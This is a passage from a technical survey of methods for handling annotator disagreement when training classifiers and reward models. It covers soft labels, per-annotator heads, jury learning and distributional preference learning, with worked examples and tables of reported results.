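The paper also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some labels at random. The table gives win rates against PaLM 2-L on the planning task.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
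|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

GDPO stayed ahead throughout, but it didn't resist the noise better than plain DPO. As flips rose from none to 30%, GDPO lost 4.4 points and DPO lost 3.6. Random flips also differ from disagreement over values, in which the same people dissent for the same reason. The paper's experiment with mixed goals is a closer analogue, because it combined comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. In that experiment, conservative DPO beat plain DPO by one point on helpfulness and two on harmlessness, and GDPO beat plain DPO by about three on each.

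### Evidence from human labels

Researchers used soft labels to train classifiers well before anyone used soft labels for chatbots. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested them on 3,221 tweets sorted by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines and 1,480 articles debunking pandemic disinformation. Each item had one to six annotators. Soft labels raised the classifiers' F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 70.2 to 71.0 on the tweets and from 67.1 to 68.2 on the articles. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy falling by about a quarter on both datasets.

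Annotators in this study also reported how confident they were. On the tweets, using their confidence to choose a single label raised F1 to 73.1, a bigger improvement than soft labels gave without confidence ratings. Combining the two gave 73.7. On the articles, the combination reached 71.1. Results varied a lot between test splits, so small differences mean little, but asking annotators for more information seems at least as useful as finding a better way to combine their votes. The study also assumes that each item has one true answer, and it mostly tested items on which confident annotators agreed. Its results therefore support using soft labels to help a classifier find the right answer, but don't show that soft labels preserve legitimate differences of opinion.

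More recent work uses human agreement to choose the training data. In *RA-DPO* (reliability-aware DPO), Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect sexist posts. Each preference pair ranked the majority's answer above its opposite, and they left the DPO loss unchanged. Agreement affected only which pairs they used and how often. For example, if at least five of six annotators agreed on a post, its pair appeared twice. A 5-to-1 split therefore counted twice in favour of the majority, and the dissenting vote was not part of the training target.

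Favoring high-agreement pairs made little difference to training. With GPT-4o as the starting model, doubling those pairs gave an F1 of 0.826 (on a scale of 0 to 1), against 0.821 for standard DPO, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training on only the highest-ranked 30% of pairs, all of them unanimous, also gave 0.821. However, random subsets of the same size did about as well in every comparison, across two datasets and three models. In a further test with only 554 pairs, a unanimous set did significantly worse than a random one on Llama. Training only on 3-to-3 splits lowered F1 to 0.653 from the untrained model's 0.724. Any single label for those pairs contradicts half the annotators, whereas a soft label would have recorded the tie.

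Agreement was more useful for deciding when the model should leave a post to a human. When GPT-4o answered only the half of posts with the highest reliability scores, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. But that score included the annotators' actual agreement, which isn't available for a new post. When the score used agreement predicted from the text instead, accuracy was 89%, barely above the 88% from using the model's confidence alone. On the two smaller models, confidence alone worked better. Detecting sexism is a yes-or-no task, so the study is only indirect evidence about training on chatbot replies.

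### How many annotators are enough

A soft label estimates the split in a population from the few people who judged the pair. The table shows what can happen when 60% of the population prefers reply *a* and each annotator votes once.

| Annotators | Typical error in the soft label | Chance that the vote is unanimous | Chance that most votes go to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 28% | 35% |
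| 4 | 24 points | 16% | 18% |
| 6 | 20 points | 5% | 18% |
| 25 | 10 points | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 | 5 points | close to 0 | 2% |

With four annotators, there is also a 35% chance of a tie. Preference datasets typically have at most three to six annotators per pair, so each pair's soft label is very rough, and with a single annotator it is the same as an ordinary label.

Rough labels can still train a good reward model. The soft-label loss is linear in *p*, so errors in individual labels cancel out on average if the model learns from many similar pairs. A thousand pairs with one judgement each are about as useful for this as 250 pairs with four each. Soft labels help most when the dataset is large and varied, and when majority-vote labels would make the reward gaps too wide.

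The errors matter much more when a model trains on the same pairs often enough to memorise them, because it then learns each pair's accidental split. They also matter when a developer filters by agreement. With three annotators, keeping only unanimous pairs would retain more than a quarter of those on which the population is split 60/40, and in some of these all three annotators would have chosen the less popular reply.

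Adding a constant to the vote counts, as Cho and colleagues do, guards against reading too much into four votes, but it also weakens the signal from real agreement. With *c* = 1, a 4-to-0 vote gives a gap of about 1.6 whether the whole population agrees or the four annotators happened to agree, and a 3-to-1 vote gives 0.69 instead of the 1.10 it would give without the constant. As a cheaper alternative to recruiting more people, Wu and colleagues asked each annotator for a confidence rating and a second choice. The equivalent for preference pairs would be to ask how strong the preference is, as the MultiPref team did.

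## Predicting each annotator with separate heads and juries

Vote counts don't show whether the same people dissent each time. Annotator-specific heads and juries of modelled annotators can capture this because they use data on who gave each label. Researchers built both to classify toxic or hateful posts, so most of the evidence about them comes from short texts with simple labels or ratings, not chatbot replies.

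### One network, many heads

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a widely used version of the first method. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, describes two similar designs from 2018. In Davani and colleagues' version, a shared encoder (the language model BERT) turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator's head is a single layer that turns those numbers into the probability that this annotator would call the text hateful. Training minimises

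$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

where *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the label that annotator *j* gave to text *x<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the prediction of that annotator's head, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. *A<sub>i</sub>* is the set of annotators who labelled the text, so the loss ignores everyone else.

Suppose annotators 2, 7 and 11 out of 18 labelled a post. Training on their labels updates only those three annotators' heads and the encoder that all 18 heads share. For a new post, every head makes a prediction, and the developer then combines the predictions, usually by majority vote.

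Davani and colleagues compared this design, which they call multi-task, with two others. The ensemble trains a separate model on each annotator's labels. The multi-label model uses one encoder for all annotators and one output layer with a slot for each. They tested all three on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and the time needed to train on 80% of the data.

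| Model | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task (separate heads) | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst on the majority label because some of its models had few posts to learn from. Separate heads avoided that problem and added almost no training time. They also predicted the majority label slightly better than a classifier trained only on that label. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority votes are inconsistent labels, since two similar posts can get opposite labels just because different people judged them.

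The heads' 2.2-point gain over the single classifier on the majority label is modest, and it came with a trade-off. The single classifier caught 69% of the hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. The heads caught 60%, and 59% of the posts they flagged were hateful. Davani and colleagues credit the separate layers for the heads' advantage over the multi-label model. But for yes-or-no labels, both designs amount to one set of final weights per annotator, so the 2.5-point gap between them probably reflects details of training. The gain over the single classifier is no larger than this gap.

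### Predicting how much people disagree

Separate heads also predict how divided annotators will be. If *k* of *n* annotators call a post hateful, the variance of their labels is *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*², which is 0 when they agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Applying the same formula to the heads' labels gives the predicted variance. For example, one Gab post asked whether the Democrats were guilty of treason. A quarter of its annotators called it hateful, a variance of 0.19. Seven of the 18 heads predicted "hateful", a variance of 0.24. The single classifier labelled the post hateful.

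Across the Gab posts, this predicted variance tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a single classifier's uncertainty: the probability the classifier gave to its answer, and how much its answers varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. The predicted variance also helped flag mistakes, averaging 0.17 when the heads' majority verdict was wrong and 0.05 when it was right.

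But Davani and colleagues also trained a plain model to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text, and it did about as well as the heads, with a correlation of 0.47. Developers therefore need a head for each annotator only if they want to predict who will be on which side, not just how divided people will be.

### When annotators supply few labels

A head can learn only from its own annotator's labels, which is a problem when some annotators label far less than others. Davani and colleagues saw this in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine of them supplied fewer than 1,000 labels for training, and six supplied fewer than 100. Few posts expressed any given emotion, so some heads had no positive examples. Separate heads beat the single classifier on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more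 than 1,000 labels, they beat it on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem by averaging each annotator's F1 score, so that someone with ten labels counted as much as someone with a thousand. It replaces the heads with annotator embeddings. The model learns a list of numbers for each annotator and adds it to the numbers for the text, then one shared output layer makes the prediction. Training also pulls together the embeddings of people who gave a text the same label and limits how large the embeddings can grow.

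| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Majority label for everyone | Separate heads | Annotator embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

When every annotator counted equally, separate heads did worse on all three datasets than a model that predicted the same answer for everyone. They did 2 to 7 points better than that model when every label counted equally, so they mainly help with annotators who labeled many examples. On the offensive tweets, the gap in accuracy between the least active quarter of annotators and the rest was 0.14 with heads and 0.06 with embeddings.

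Both methods were fairer than the single model to annotators who disagreed with the majority. On the offensive tweets, the single model's accuracy differed by 0.14 between the quarter of annotators who least often sided with the majority and everyone else. The gap was 0.07 for both other methods.

If the shared output layer is linear, adding this kind of annotator embedding shifts that person's score by the same amount for every text. The model can then capture that one annotator is stricter than another, but not that one objects to sexism and the other to blasphemy. In a preference pair, the shift applies to both replies and cancels, so the model predicts the same preference for everyone. A reward model therefore needs to weight the features of a reply differently for each annotator, which separate heads can do because each has its own weights.

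Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used a more flexible form of embedding. Their model adds the annotator's embedding at the input, with a weight that depends on the text, and passes the result through the whole network so that the annotator's identity can interact with the content. A second embedding summarises the labels the person gave to other texts. The two embeddings made the model less than 1% larger and improved performance by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators each. On GoEmotions, annotator embeddings raised one model's accuracy from 63% to 70%, while writing the annotator's ID into the text lowered it to 61%.

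### Grouping annotators who agree

A third remedy is to pool the labels of like-minded annotators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts that both had labelled, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the annotators into groups, usually three. A majority vote within each group decides that group's label for each text, and the model has one head per group. The method needs no information about annotators beyond anonymous IDs.

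Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They applied clustering to the 15 datasets with more annotators in total than labels per text. In one of these, 11 annotators labelled social media posts in Nigerian Pidgin as positive, negative or neutral. One annotator labelled 46% of the posts and another only 4%. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for this dataset and three others.

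| Dataset | Majority vote | One head per annotator | One head per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin sentiment | 23.5 | 25.1 | 62.5 |
| English emotion (GoEmotions) | 46.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| English hate speech (Gab) | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo hate speech | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |

Clustered heads beat individual heads on 11 of the 15 datasets, but the median gain was only 2 points. The largest gains are doubtful because the models used for comparison may not have learned the task. About 55% of the Nigerian Pidgin posts are negative, so a model that labeled every post negative would have a macro-F1 of about 24. The majority-vote model and the individual heads scored almost exactly that, which suggests that they had failed to learn. Belay and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, and different settings might have fixed the problem.

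They also scored every method by how well it predicted the overall majority label. Their results therefore show that clusters learn the majority view efficiently, but not that they preserve dissent. Some dissent is lost by design, because each cluster uses its members' majority label. Grouping people who agree should lose less of it than grouping them at random.

None of these remedies models someone who has labelled nothing. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on the same annotators. A developer could match a newcomer to a cluster, but only after the newcomer had labelled some texts that the cluster's members had also judged.

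Better models of individuals also increase the privacy risk. A head trained on someone's judgements of hate speech is a record of that person's views on sensitive subjects, and Davani and colleagues warn that it could threaten annotators' anonymity, particularly in a small pool. They recommend releasing individual labels only in anonymised form and with consent. They also warn that keeping only the heads that best predict the majority could exclude dissenters even more thoroughly than a majority vote does.

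### How a jury reaches a verdict

Models of individual annotators leave open whose predictions should count. Davani and colleagues gave every head one vote, so the makeup of the annotator pool decided the outcome. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made this an explicit choice. Their method works in five steps:

1. The model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a comment, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
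2. The developer allocates the jury's seats, twelve by default. A seat can specify a characteristic, such as being a conservative woman, or a particular annotator.
3. The program fills the seats at random with annotators who fit and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the tests) and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.
5. The developer inspects the predicted votes, including the dissenting ones, before deciding whether to rely on this jury.

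The prediction model combines a language model with a design from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The model multiplies features, so the effect of a text can depend on who is reading it. A film recommender can usually draw on other people's ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so this model has to rely on how each annotator rated similar comments.

Taking a median limits the effect of a few badly modelled jurors, because they distort only some of the draws. The median doesn't help if the model is wrong about most jurors in the same way. The program also reports how many juries with the same makeup would have reached the opposite verdict, which shows how firm the verdict is.

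An invented example shows the effect of the seats. Under a news story about a woman's promotion, someone comments, "They needed a woman for the poster." Annotators rate toxicity from 0 to 4, and a jury average of 1 or more counts as toxic. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 among men and 1.3 among women, with plenty of variation within each group. A developer first tries a jury of eight men and four women. One draw might give these predicted ratings:

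- Men: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.7
- Women: 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4

They add up to 10, so the average is 0.83 and this jury finds the comment acceptable. With the seat numbers reversed, the expected average is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.6 + 8 \times 1.3}{12} = 1.07$$

and the verdict changes. The table assumes that individual ratings typically differ from their group's average by 0.6.

| Jury | Expected average | Draws that find the comment toxic | Verdict |
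|---|---|---|---|
| 8 men, 4 women | 0.83 | about 17% | Not toxic |
| 5 men, 7 women | 1.01 | about 52% | Toxic |
| 4 men, 8 women | 1.07 | about 65% | Toxic |

The middle row shows what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, which reverses the verdict with the smallest change to the seats. Their program finds this jury automatically. Here, replacing three men with women is enough, so the developer can see that the decision depends heavily on the jury's makeup.

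The result also depends on how the jury's ratings are combined. In the draw above, one man in eight and half of the women gave a rating of 1 or more. At those rates, four or five members of a jury of four men and eight women would consider the comment toxic. A majority vote would therefore label it non-toxic, while averaging the ratings would label it toxic because some of the women's ratings are high.

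The jury's seats can also depend on a post's subject. A developer might keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women when a post concerns harassment of women, or to Black annotators when it concerns racism. The software displays each juror's predicted rating beside the range for that juror's group. It also shows the juror's past ratings and how accurately the model has predicted them.

### How accurate the predicted jurors are

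Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments. When the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

The researchers tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen in training. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted and an actual rating on the 0-to-4 scale, was 0.61. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, had an error of 0.90, and a version of the jury model that was given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, even though each had given so few ratings. The 0.81 is also a rough estimate of the model's error for a newcomer who had given demographic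 details but no ratings.

The ordinary classifier's error also varied more between annotator groups. It was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the jury model.

To test whole juries, the researchers used 550 comments, each rated by ten annotators, and compared the average of the ten predicted ratings with the average of the ten real ones. The jury model's error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. The test shows that errors about individuals partly cancel in an average. However, these juries were made up of whoever happened to rate each comment, and juries chosen by a developer could do worse if they rely on small groups. For example, only 54 annotators in the test data were Hispanic, male and conservative.

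Some of the gain in predicting individual annotators may come from learning who is strict and who is lenient. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work on the same dataset that made individual predictions far more accurate by adding a single offset for each annotator. This offset cancels in preference pairs, so the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61 probably overstates what the method would add to a reward model trained on comparisons.

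### What moderators did with juries

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to compose juries for an imaginary social media site. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries.

The moderators chose much more varied juries than the dataset would have supplied. White people made up 74% of the dataset's annotators, while the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted.

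On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Two annotators of the same comment disagreed 46% of the time when a jury had reversed the decision and 37% of the time when it had not. The jury model also predicted the ratings of the kinds of people the moderators had chosen more accurately, with an error of 0.62 compared with the classifier's 1.05.

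The juries differed from the ordinary classifier both in their makeup and in using models of individuals, so the 13.6% of decisions that were reversed can't be attributed to makeup alone. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury drawn at random from the whole dataset would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices. The study also doesn't show that the imaginary site's users would have preferred the new decisions.

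### Whose judgement a jury represents

Allocating seats by group risks stereotyping. Even if women rate a comment as more toxic on average, a particular woman may not. Inferring an individual's rating from the group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Gordon and colleagues guard against it by modelling individuals and showing how widely each group's members differ. But over many draws, the median verdict is close to the average of the groups' predicted ratings, weighted by their seats, so the disagreement shown within a group has little effect on the verdict.

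Group membership may also add little once a model has information about individuals. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* with 5,002 annotators from the same collection of toxicity ratings. They gave each person a separate head, then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. The added layers did not significantly improve performance. For women, F1 was 62.2 without the layers, 62.3 with them, and 62.4 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

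This is consistent with the jury results. Gordon and colleagues showed that individual information improves on group information alone, while Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding group information helps when a model already has individual information. Groups could still have different views on average. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, and combinations such as gender and education might have helped. Still, demographic labels look like a poor substitute for asking people what they think, and a developer who wants to represent a viewpoint might do better to choose jurors by their past judgements.

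Giving a small group more jury seats also gives more weight to the few annotators who represent it. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' sample identified as non-binary. The model's F1 for them was 56, compared with 68 for men, and their score varied widely between test splits. A jury that greatly increases their share may rely on its least certain predictions.

A more basic objection is that people don't take part in the juries that model them. Real jurors hear arguments, question one another and sometimes change their minds. A modelled juror is extrapolated from perhaps 20 of one person's ratings, and that person may never learn of the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their juries don't deliberate and warn that a platform could use the juries to avoid blame for its decisions. The objection is stronger for juries of simulated stakeholders, in which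 a language model plays the jurors.

Someone also has to choose who sits on the jury. A developer could exclude the people a decision affects. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer could also select racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They propose that organisations publish the makeup of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. They also suggest a way to contest the selection, similar to the rule that lets parties in US trials object when the other side removes jurors for a prohibited reason.

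Ordinary training also involves this choice, because recruiting annotators and taking a majority vote determines whose views count. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports on chatbot training often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose annotators and whether they keep disagreement or average it out. Publishing the jury's makeup would at least let people criticize the choice, but it wouldn't give the developer the authority to make that choice for others.

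### From toxic comments to chatbot replies

Turning annotator heads into a reward model takes little new mathematics. The shared network reads the prompt and the reply, and each head outputs a reward for one annotator instead of the probability of a label. Each of an annotator's judgements adds the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed from the rewards that annotator's head outputs.

A model with a separate head for each annotator could distinguish annotators who split into two camps from annotators who are all undecided, because the heads would disagree sharply in the first case and make similar predictions in the second. Each head is also close to a reward fitted to one user, although a chatbot's users are rarely the people who annotated its training data.

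Some later work on reward models does not model each annotator. For instance, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) cites jury learning but uses soft labels and gives each reply an average score and a spread. One practical obstacle to modelling each annotator is the amount of data per person. MultiPref has roughly 210 judgements per annotator, close to the 192 labels per person in the irony dataset, where separate heads predicted the average annotator slightly worse than the majority label did. HelpSteer2 has far fewer per annotator, so clusters or flexible embeddings would probably suit it better than separate heads.

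If the predictions are good enough, a jury can reverse the ranking of two replies, which soft labels can't do. Suppose 75% of annotators consistently prefer a reply that agrees with the user and 25% prefer one that corrects the user. A jury with seven of its twelve seats reserved for people who usually prefer corrections would choose the correction.

To do this, the developer has to identify those people from their past judgements. Assigning jury seats by demographic group would help only if some groups favoured correction more than others. If the split were 75 to 25 in every group, changing the jury's demographic makeup would not change the expected verdict.

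## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

Annotator-specific heads and juries depend on records of who gave each label, which most distributional reward models don't use. These models give each reply a range of possible scores. A reply that everyone finds decent can therefore have the same average score as one that some people love and others hate, but a narrower spread. Soft labels can express this disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two replies' rewards.

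### Two versions of distributional preference learning

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which has a mean-and-variance version and a categorical version. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each reply. The reply's score is a draw from the normal distribution with those values, and different draws stand for different hidden contexts, such as different annotators. The chance that reply *a* beats reply *b* is the chance that its draw is higher:

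$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the logistic function does. When an annotator prefers *a* to *b*, the loss is −log *P*(*a* ≻ *b*).

Suppose *a* has a mean of 1 and *b* has a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the denominator is 0.71 and *a* wins about 92% of the time. If the standard deviation of *a* is 2 instead, the denominator is 2.06 and *a* wins about 69% of the time, although its average advantage is the same. A Bradley–Terry model would have to represent the 69% as a reward gap of about 0.8.

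One pair of replies isn't enough to distinguish a wide spread of scores from a small advantage. Two replies with standard deviations of 0.5 and means 0.34 apart would also give 69%. Comparing *a* with other replies reveals the difference. Against a much worse reply, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divisive version of *a* loses about 3% of the time, while the mildly better version almost never loses. Since many datasets have only two replies per prompt, the model has to learn from other prompts which kinds of reply are divisive.

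In the categorical version, the network gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. When *a* wins, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, w_{ij}$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are possible scores for *a* and *b*. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if *u<sub>i</sub>* is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if the two are equal. For example, if *b* always scores 5/9, while *a* scores 8/9 with probability 0.7 and 1/9 with probability 0.3, then *a* wins 70% of the time. This version can represent two camps with nobody in between, which a normal curve can't.

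### Scoring by a low percentile

To rank replies, a developer has to reduce each distribution to one number. The mean is the obvious choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried the 1st percentile, which a reply's score would exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33*s*, so it penalises replies whose scores are widely spread.

| Standard deviation of *a* | Share preferring *a* | 1st percentile of *a* | 1st percentile of *b* | Higher by mean | Higher by 1st percentile |
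|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | −0.16 | −1.16 | *a* | *a* |
| 2 | 69% | −3.65 | −1.16 | *a* | *b* |

The choice reverses once the standard deviation of *a* passes about 0.93. At that point the model still predicts that 83% of annotators would prefer *a*. Scoring by the 1st percentile therefore nearly gives a small group a veto. This scoring would also penalise replies that agree with the user only if annotators disagree about such replies.

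### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model might output a wide distribution because annotators disagree or because it was trained on too little data to predict their scores. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. Suppose annotators' ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 2. An average of four ratings typically misses the true average by 1 point and an average of 400 by 0.1, but the individual ratings still have a standard deviation of 2.

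DPL aims to model only the disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that its distributions need not narrow to a point even with unlimited data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise separates whose preferences a reward model represents from how reliably developers can estimate it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the reliability of the estimate. In its model, annotators share one true reward, so disagreement never comes from a difference in taste. They differ in how reliably they choose the better reply, and some tend to choose the worse one.

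A reward model that outputs a distribution of scores may not reflect disagreement between annotators. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each generated image, although its training data usually contain one score per image. The paper calls this a predictive distribution, not an observed distribution of annotators' scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets the width of a distribution as the model's confidence and separate peaks in the same distribution as disagreement between annotators.

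To check whether a wide spread of scores comes from annotator disagreement or too little data, a developer could train several models on different samples of the data. If the models' mean scores for a reply differ widely, the models had too little data. If the means are similar and every model outputs a wide spread, annotator disagreement is the more likely explanation.

### How well DPL detected a planted conflict

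Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators had compared replies for helpfulness and honesty and others for harmlessness. At first the reward models could infer the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The experiment tests whether DPL can detect a conflict between two instructions, which is easier to define than a conflict between people.

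They measured the conflict with a version of explained variance, a standard statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the mean score varies from reply to reply, and the added term is the average variance within each reply's score distribution. If the text of a reply fully determined its score, *r*² would be 1. The more the score depends on hidden context, the lower *r*² is.

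| Training data | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the average variance within a reply's score distribution was about 12% of the variance between replies on the helpfulness data and 89% on the combined data. But *r*² depends heavily on the version. A value of 0.53 indicates a conflict in one version and a single instruction in the other, so it makes sense to compare datasets only within the same version. Part of the difference may come from a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which the researchers added to stabilise the categorical version's training.

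They then tested low-percentile scoring on 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. Each prompt had one safe reply and one harmful reply, written by ChatGPT and Claude. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it picked the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts. All five rows are for models trained on the combined data.

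| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without low-percentile scoring, both DPL models chose harmful replies more often than the standard model did, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. Low-percentile scoring helped because the harmful replies scored well under one instruction and badly under the other, which gave them a wide spread of scores. It cut the categorical model's harmful choices from 60 to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model. With the same scoring, the mean-and-variance model chose the harmful reply on only nine fewer prompts than the standard model. A reward model trained on the harmlessness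 labels alone chose the harmful reply just 3.7% of the time, but it picked the more helpful reply no more often than chance.

In this experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing replies but did not train a policy on the scores, so the results don't show how such training would affect a chatbot's behavior.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Two groups of annotators can vote identically even though a different reply has the higher average utility in each group, as the earlier example of an even split showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that any method that always computes the same rewards from the same data will fail to rank replies by average utility for some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of replies.

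The theorem applies to DPL too. DPL gets its averages by assuming a shape for the distribution, and the data can't confirm that shape. In the mean-and-variance version, the curve is normal and therefore symmetric, so *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is above one half exactly when *a* has the higher mean, and an even split requires equal means. Ranking two replies by their means therefore always favors the one the model predicts a majority would prefer.

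In the Pell Grant example, 80% of annotators lost 1 unit of utility from seeing information about the grant and 20% gained 10, so showing it was better on average. But a mean-and-variance model that correctly predicts the 80% vote for hiding the information must give hiding it a higher mean. The categorical version could represent a minority that gains a great deal, but a minority that gains only slightly would produce the same votes, so the comparisons give no evidence for one over the other.

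Low percentiles have a further problem, because comparisons don't fix a common zero point for different people. Low-percentile scoring protects whoever stands to lose, but comparisons alone can't distinguish a loss from a missed gain. Suppose hiding the grant information is worth 0 to everyone. The 1st percentile for showing it is then −1, so low-percentile scoring hides it. Now suppose instead that showing it is worth 0 to everyone, while hiding it is worth +1 to the 80% and −10 to the rest. Each person's preference is as strong as before and the averages are still 1.2 apart, but the 1st percentile for hiding it is −10, so low-percentile scoring shows it.

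Even when the scores are normally distributed, comparisons don't determine their scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Neither change affects *r*² or a ranking by percentile. But doubling the scores doubles their weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the base model, and a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning without a unit.

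The paper's remedy is to collect two coarse judgements of each reply, which it calls anchors: whether the reply clears a low quality threshold τ₁, and whether it clears a higher one τ₂. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of clearing them, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a score that has a 69% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the chance of exceeding 0 were 98% instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 0.5. Adding judgements of single replies to the comparisons therefore separates the two cases in the earlier example.

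In experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, a plain mean-and-variance model trained on soft labels did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model. When trained on MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model reached 73.2% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, and the Bradley–Terry model reached 71.7%. Models with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. But on PPE-P, a second benchmark, a model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

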